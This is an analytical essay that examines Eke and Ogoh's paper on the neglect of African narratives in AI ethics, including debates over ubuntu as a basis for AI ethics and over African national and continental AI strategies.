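The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who coined the term, distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less than they should because of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves a truthful witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience because their group had little part in creating the concepts their society shares. Fricker's best-known example is a woman whose boss harassed her before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

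Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues that the neglect of African values in AI is mainly a testimonial injustice, because people ignore these values due to their African origin. He thinks barriers to joining global discussions of AI are a better example of hermeneutical injustice.

Eke and Ogoh's definition describes testimonial injustice, but most of the reasons they give for the absence of African narratives are barriers to joining the discussion. Weak science teaching and the cost of publishing, for example, can keep Africans out without anyone disbelieving what an African says. On Yilma's reading, these barriers fit hermeneutical injustice. That is doubtful on Fricker's stricter account, because a scholar who can't afford a journal's fees may still understand her own situation.

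The charge of testimonial injustice depends on prejudice, but Eke and Ogoh call the prejudices behind the neglect of African expertise "a discussion for another paper". The prejudice may well exist. They mention the small number of Black Africans in the technology industry, which prejudice could help explain, but so could the poor science education they also describe. A better test would be to send some reviewers a paper on AI ethics under the name of a Nigerian university, send others the same paper under the name of a British one, and compare the scores.

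### The recommendations and the urgency of science education

Eke and Ogoh recommend four things:

- Identify and promote "people-centric" AI narratives, including histories, myths, folklore, beliefs and public dialogue, and take them into account in design.
- Anchor AI ethics in African principles such as ubuntu and ujamaa.
- Make science education a priority, along with technology, engineering and mathematics.
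- Include more African voices in the global discussion of AI and in the teams that build systems for African communities.

Eke and Ogoh also list tasks for policymakers, industry and researchers. These include mapping how people in different African cultures experience and imagine AI, building a shared database of African AI work, and making African scholarship more visible abroad. They want the media to report who is behind AI systems in Africa, and ask the African Union and other regional and national bodies to make African participation a priority. They don't estimate costs, set deadlines or say which task each body should do first.

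Eke and Ogoh single out science education as the most urgent of the four recommendations, which is surprising in a paper about forgotten stories. If designers don't know African myths and values, collecting and publishing them looks like the more direct remedy. Teaching more children science could produce engineers who grew up on the same Hollywood films as everyone else.

Eke and Ogoh's reasons for choosing science education have little to do with narratives. They argue that scientific skills lead to lasting careers in AI, help people think critically, and are best started early. The two are still connected, because if the people who build AI decide whose ideas go into it, Africa needs more builders. Eke and Ogoh also link them directly, since they want science education itself to be "anchored on African ethical principles" so that it promotes African-centred narratives.

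They don't describe such a lesson, and it is hard to see what ubuntu would change in a class on fractions. Teaching about AI is more promising. In South Africa, the University of the Western Cape worked with a theatre company and a high school on *The Final Spring*, a play about a robot. The survey authors, writing in The Conversation, give it as an example of explaining AI through storytelling. They also report that only 4% of South Africans learn about AI through formal education, so schools could do much more. But they call for a general understanding of AI, including among older people, which is a different goal from training engineers.

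Science education is also slow. A child who started school in 2024 will be old enough to build AI systems in the late 2030s at the earliest. Eke and Ogoh want Africans to discuss AI ethics before governments write their AI policies, but the African Union adopted its continental strategy in July 2024, less than two years after their paper came out.

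## How later writers have cited the paper, and the dispute over ubuntu

In October 2022, two months after the paper came out, Josepine Fernow, a science communicator and coordinator at Uppsala University's research ethics centre in Sweden, wrote about it on the centre's Ethics Blog. She writes that the paper "shines a light on some of the missing narratives", which gives it too much credit, since Eke and Ogoh don't recount any African narratives. The rest of her summary is mostly accurate, but she lists weak science education among the reasons why the absence of these narratives matters, whereas Eke and Ogoh give it as a cause of the absence.

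Scholars have cited the paper mainly for the problem it describes and the remedy it proposes. *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) cites it in at least five places, mostly for the claims that Western practices transfer badly to Africa and that global data ethics treats African knowledge unjustly. But it also cites the paper as a survey of "perceptions and concerns among African data science practitioners". The paper doesn't support that description, since the workshop's participants may have been neither African nor practitioners.

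Yilma cites the paper three times. He first cites it as an example of the charge that AI ethics excludes African narratives, which he says he isn't trying to show is true. The other two citations are about ubuntu. In one, he lists Eke and Ogoh among scholars who think ubuntu would add a concern for relationships to an AI ethics founded on rationalism, and refers readers to pages 1–3 and 6. But Eke and Ogoh never discuss rationalism, and ubuntu appears on the first three pages only as a keyword.

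Eke also returned to the subject as co-editor of *Responsible AI in Africa* (Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye, 2023). The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh signed the book's foreword in January 2022, before the paper came out, and he also writes of a "forgetting" of Africa in AI ethics. He thinks Western biases and stereotypes are probably the cause. Eke and Ogoh left the question of why Africa was forgotten for another paper.

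### The proposal

Eke and Ogoh give one paragraph to their proposal to base AI ethics on ubuntu and ujamaa. They think these principles shape how Africans understand the ties between a person and society, and that African ideas of solidarity, trust, human rights, fairness and responsibility come from the same traditions. They want local principles because the terms of AI ethics mean different things in different cultures. If so, a code of ethics written in Brussels could fit badly in Kampala even if its terms were the right ones.

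They don't give an example, but a system that decides on loans might be one. If fairness means judging each applicant on their own record, the system should ignore the applicant's relatives. On a more communal idea of fairness, relatives who would help with repayments make the applicant a better risk, and a refusal also affects them. Critics say nobody can answer questions like whether ubuntu favours the second idea.

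Eke and Ogoh translate ujamaa as "brotherhood" and leave out its political history. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, used the word for his version of socialism, and in the 1970s his government moved millions of people into planned villages, often by force. An ethic of community may protect people from foreign companies, but it can also help a government that claims to speak for the community.

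### Whether ubuntu has definite content

Yilma, who works at the University of Leeds's law school, also wants an African ethics of AI. He doubts that ubuntu can provide one, and his first objection is that nobody has turned it into a clear set of principles. Some scholars list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, which he finds too general. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked governments to consider African values when they write rules for AI. It listed ubuntu and "communitarian ethos" separately, although ubuntu is itself communitarian. It also included freedom from discrimination, which is not unique to Africa.

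UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, from the same year, doesn't mention ubuntu by name. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who helped draft it, has written that the group added a passage on interconnected societies to include ubuntu, along with Buddhism and Taoism. Because the passage has to fit all three, it can't contain much that is specific to any of them.

Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, favours one of the more definite versions of ubuntu, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. In this version, an act is right if it honours people for their natural capacity to relate harmoniously with others. Relating harmoniously involves identifying with others (sharing their goals and thinking in terms of "we") and showing solidarity (sympathising with them and acting for their good).

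In Metz's account of this principle, something can be part of a community just by receiving other people's solidarity. Segun therefore thinks that care robots and robot nannies could deserve moral consideration, while autonomous weapons probably couldn't. A utilitarian would first ask whether the robot can feel pleasure or pain. The principle must have content to lead to the conclusion about nannies, even if that conclusion seems strange.

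Segun also describes a rival version, in which relationships matter because people become full persons through them. A man who has badly harmed his neighbours keeps his dignity in Metz's version, because he still has the capacity for good relationships, but in the rival version he may have failed to become a full person. That idea would be worrying if it guided the design of a police algorithm.

Yilma's first objection therefore succeeds against Eke and Ogoh, who offer little more than a motto and a translation, but it is weaker against the philosophers. He also defines African ethical perspectives too narrowly, as values unique to communities on the continent, and so discounts solidarity because other people prize it too. Segun answers this kind of argument by noting that American football is American even though people play it in other countries. Eke and Ogoh only need values that are familiar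 to Africans.

### From a proverb to a design

Yilma's second objection is that developers can't work out what to build from the ubuntu saying "a person is a person through others". He accepts that engineers can design technology around values, but only if the values are clear enough. Writers have described ubuntu as a worldview, a doctrine and a philosophy, and have applied it to subjects as different as reconciliation and business. According to a history he cites, the popular wording dates only from the early 1990s.

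Much of this also applies to the Western principles he compares it with. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks for fairness in its AI guidelines, and a developer has to decide what fairness means before building it into a system. But computer scientists have spent years turning fairness into tests, such as comparing a system's error rates for different groups, and ubuntu has had far less of this work.

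Barrett and colleagues collected 50 documents on African philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and human-computer interaction, and drew from them six major principles and nineteen minor ones, each with a recommended practice or policy. One of the minor principles is community consensus. In the tradition they describe, elders discuss a matter until everyone agrees, instead of taking a majority vote. For a data project, this would mean consulting the intended users regularly, teaching them enough about the technology to form an informed opinion, and recording disagreements.

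Barrett and colleagues apply the framework to BACE, a start-up that uses facial recognition to verify people's identity and help prevent financial fraud in Ghana. BACE collected images from the local community because such systems tend to perform badly on Black faces. The researchers also ask whether the team found out if local people were comfortable with the product. Developers get much more useful guidance from this question than from a proverb, since a developer who cared only about equal error rates might not ask it.

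However, one of the researchers coded all the documents. She describes herself as a Jamaican-American who was educated in the United States and speaks only English. The team did not have African practitioners judge whether the framework is usable, leaving that to future work. The framework also isn't independent support for Eke and Ogoh, since their paper is one of its sources.

The principles can conflict too. Barrett and colleagues want developers to seek consensus and to put women at the centre. A developer can't easily do both in a village where male elders object to a women's health app. Barrett and colleagues recommend negotiation in such cases but don't say which principle should take priority.

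They also checked seven other frameworks against their nineteen principles, including ones by feminists, Muslim data scientists and Indigenous peoples in North America. None covered more than 68% of them. The test only counted principles already in the African framework, so it doesn't show that this framework is more complete. If they had started from the Muslim framework, they might have found gaps in the African one.

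All seven frameworks included the common good and community consensus, which are among the principles closest to ubuntu, but none dealt with remote and rural communities. Barrett and colleagues argue that these frameworks treat the common good more abstractly than African scholars, who connect it with repairing actual harms. Even so, the missing principle about remote and rural communities comes from where many Africans live, and a developer could adopt it without having heard of ubuntu.

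### Whose ethic it is

Yilma's third objection is that ubuntu isn't shared across Africa's 55 countries. Even its advocates describe it as southern African, and Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out about a dozen countries in the north. Yilma doubts that ubuntu is well established even in the south. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned ubuntu, but the current one doesn't. One study he cites found that ubuntu played no significant role in the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. He adds that South Africans have repeatedly attacked migrants from other African countries.

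The attacks are poor evidence, because people often fail to live up to values they sincerely hold. The constitution is better evidence but not decisive, because judges on South Africa's Constitutional Court have continued to appeal to ubuntu, as in a 2004 eviction case. It would help more to ask people in several countries what ubuntu or the nearest local idea means to them, and how they would use it to settle a dispute about, say, a family's medical data.

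Eke and Ogoh partly anticipated the objection. They warn that treating Africa as "monolithic" oversimplifies its cultures, and they want designers to understand each culture's narratives. But on the next page they write of "Africa's understanding of personhood", as if there were only one. Their warning also gives no reason why ubuntu should guide a hospital in Cairo or Dakar.

They could reply that ubuntu and ujamaa are only examples, and that each society should use its own principles. Barrett and colleagues mention several others, including the Yoruba idea of *iwa*, or good character, and the Akan idea of *onipa*, or personhood. This is the best answer to the third objection, but it makes the first two harder to answer, because someone would have to work out the content of many ethical systems instead of one. It also leaves open who would choose each society's principles. Their list also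 includes Medemer, which they describe as an Ethiopian philosophy of coming together. Medemer is also the political programme of Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who published a book of that name in 2019.

### Five national strategies

Yilma also looked for ubuntu in the AI strategies of the five African countries that had published one in English.

| Country | Year | Approach to ethics |
|---|---|---|
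| Mauritius | 2018 | A call for a code of ethics, with no author or date |
| Egypt | 2019 | No framework in the strategy, then a 2023 charter with five principles common in Western guidelines |
| Ghana | 2022 | A plan to distribute guidance, including the OECD's and UNESCO's |
| Benin | 2023 | A list of concepts including people, the planet, peace and solidarity |
| Rwanda | 2023 | A promise of practical guidelines, still unpublished when Yilma wrote |

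Yilma concludes that only Benin's strategy reflects ubuntu, and only indirectly, since it doesn't use the word. Even this may be too generous, and the true number could be none out of five. The list in Benin's strategy starts with people, the planet, prosperity and peace, which are four of the five themes of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for development, so Benin's officials may well have taken them from there. Yilma also counts solidarity in Benin's favour after arguing that there is little evidence it is an indigenous African value.

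Yilma thinks this counts against ubuntu as an African ethic. But digital ministries led the work on at least three of the strategies, and he himself suggests that drafting teams with ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics. Mauritius's officials used OECD countries as their model, so their strategy is weak evidence of what Mauritians value. The strategy fits Eke and Ogoh's complaint that AI policy neglects African ethics, though in this case the neglect came from an African government's own officials.

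### The continental strategy and after

The African Union had begun working on AI policy before Eke and Ogoh appealed to it. Its technology ministers called in 2019 for a working group to study a common African stance on AI, and its foreign ministers adopted the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024.

According to Yilma, the strategy proposes ethics guidelines that should "respect" values "such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". He thinks "respect" suggests restraint, so the guidelines would protect African values from AI without using those values to decide what ethical AI is. This reading relies heavily on one verb, and respect can require action. A doctor who respects a patient's wishes has to find out what they are and act on them. The drafters also aimed to have guidelines adapted to Africa by 2030. But he is right that they didn't explain what ubuntu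 would require. An expert panel's white paper from earlier in 2024 had a section on "defining African AI ethics", and the drafters did not take up that task.

Yilma overstates his case when he concludes that no national or continental initiative except Benin's refers to or implies ubuntu, since he himself quotes a passage from the African Union's strategy that names ubuntu.

The strategy's short description of ubuntu may be a bigger problem than the verb. It puts the community above the individual, which is only one interpretation. Segun prefers Metz's, partly because it can support individual rights. The difference matters in countries where the state uses AI to watch its citizens. Barrett and colleagues cite reports that Ethiopia, Uganda and Zimbabwe have used Chinese technology for surveillance, and such governments could quote the African Union's wording to defend the practice.

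The strategy may also have been written in a hurry for another purpose. In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) believe that most of the drafting took place between April and July 2024, and argue that the African Union wanted the strategy mainly for negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024. The head of the African Union's commission said at the time that the strategy would be an advocacy instrument in those talks.

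The drafters cited the European Union, Canada and Britain as examples of regulation, although Canada had not passed its AI bill and Britain had no such law. Ethiopia has since drafted an AI law that largely follows the EU in sorting systems by risk. This looks like the borrowing that Eke and Ogoh feared, though a borrowed law isn't necessarily a bad one, since a ban on a dangerous system could protect Ethiopians as well as Europeans.

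*AI "Ethics Shopping" and "Governance Shrinking" in Africa* (Nkwo and Adamu, 2024) also criticises African AI policy as mimicry of the West, and recommends that governments nationalise data. Nationalisation might strengthen governments against foreign companies, but it wouldn't settle which values they should follow, and it would give them more information about their citizens.

Eke and Ogoh have since studied policy themselves, in an article with Bernd Stahl on six North African countries. As Yilma and Wodajo summarise it, they found that AI governance there increasingly resembles that of Europe and North America, and doesn't match the more Africa-centred approach the continental strategy seems to take. In the same collection, the writer Nanjala Nyabola criticises superficial uses of ubuntu. Unlike Yilma, she wants scholars to engage more deeply with African philosophy, and she thinks the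 continental strategy is heading in the right direction, at least ethically.

In April 2025 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights published a draft study on AI. Yilma quotes a passage from it that names ubuntu and describes identifying the right values as "the initial step". The study leaves that step to African governments and others. Eke and Ogoh had called for much the same work nearly three years earlier.

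The African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, from the same month, deals more with whose views are heard. Yilma and Wodajo report that the African Union and almost all its members signed it. The declaration endorses a scientific panel of experts from Africa and the diaspora to advise on AI's risks, opportunities and economic effects. This is close to Eke and Ogoh's call for more African voices, but a panel of Africans won't necessarily use African ethics. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the idea, since UN members had already agreed to create a similar global panel.

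Whitehead (2026), in *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*, reports that African and European organisations have also started a project that combines research on the values themselves with advocacy. The project is due to end in 2030, the year by which the African Union wants its ethics guidelines, so the people writing the guidelines may have to start before the research is finished.
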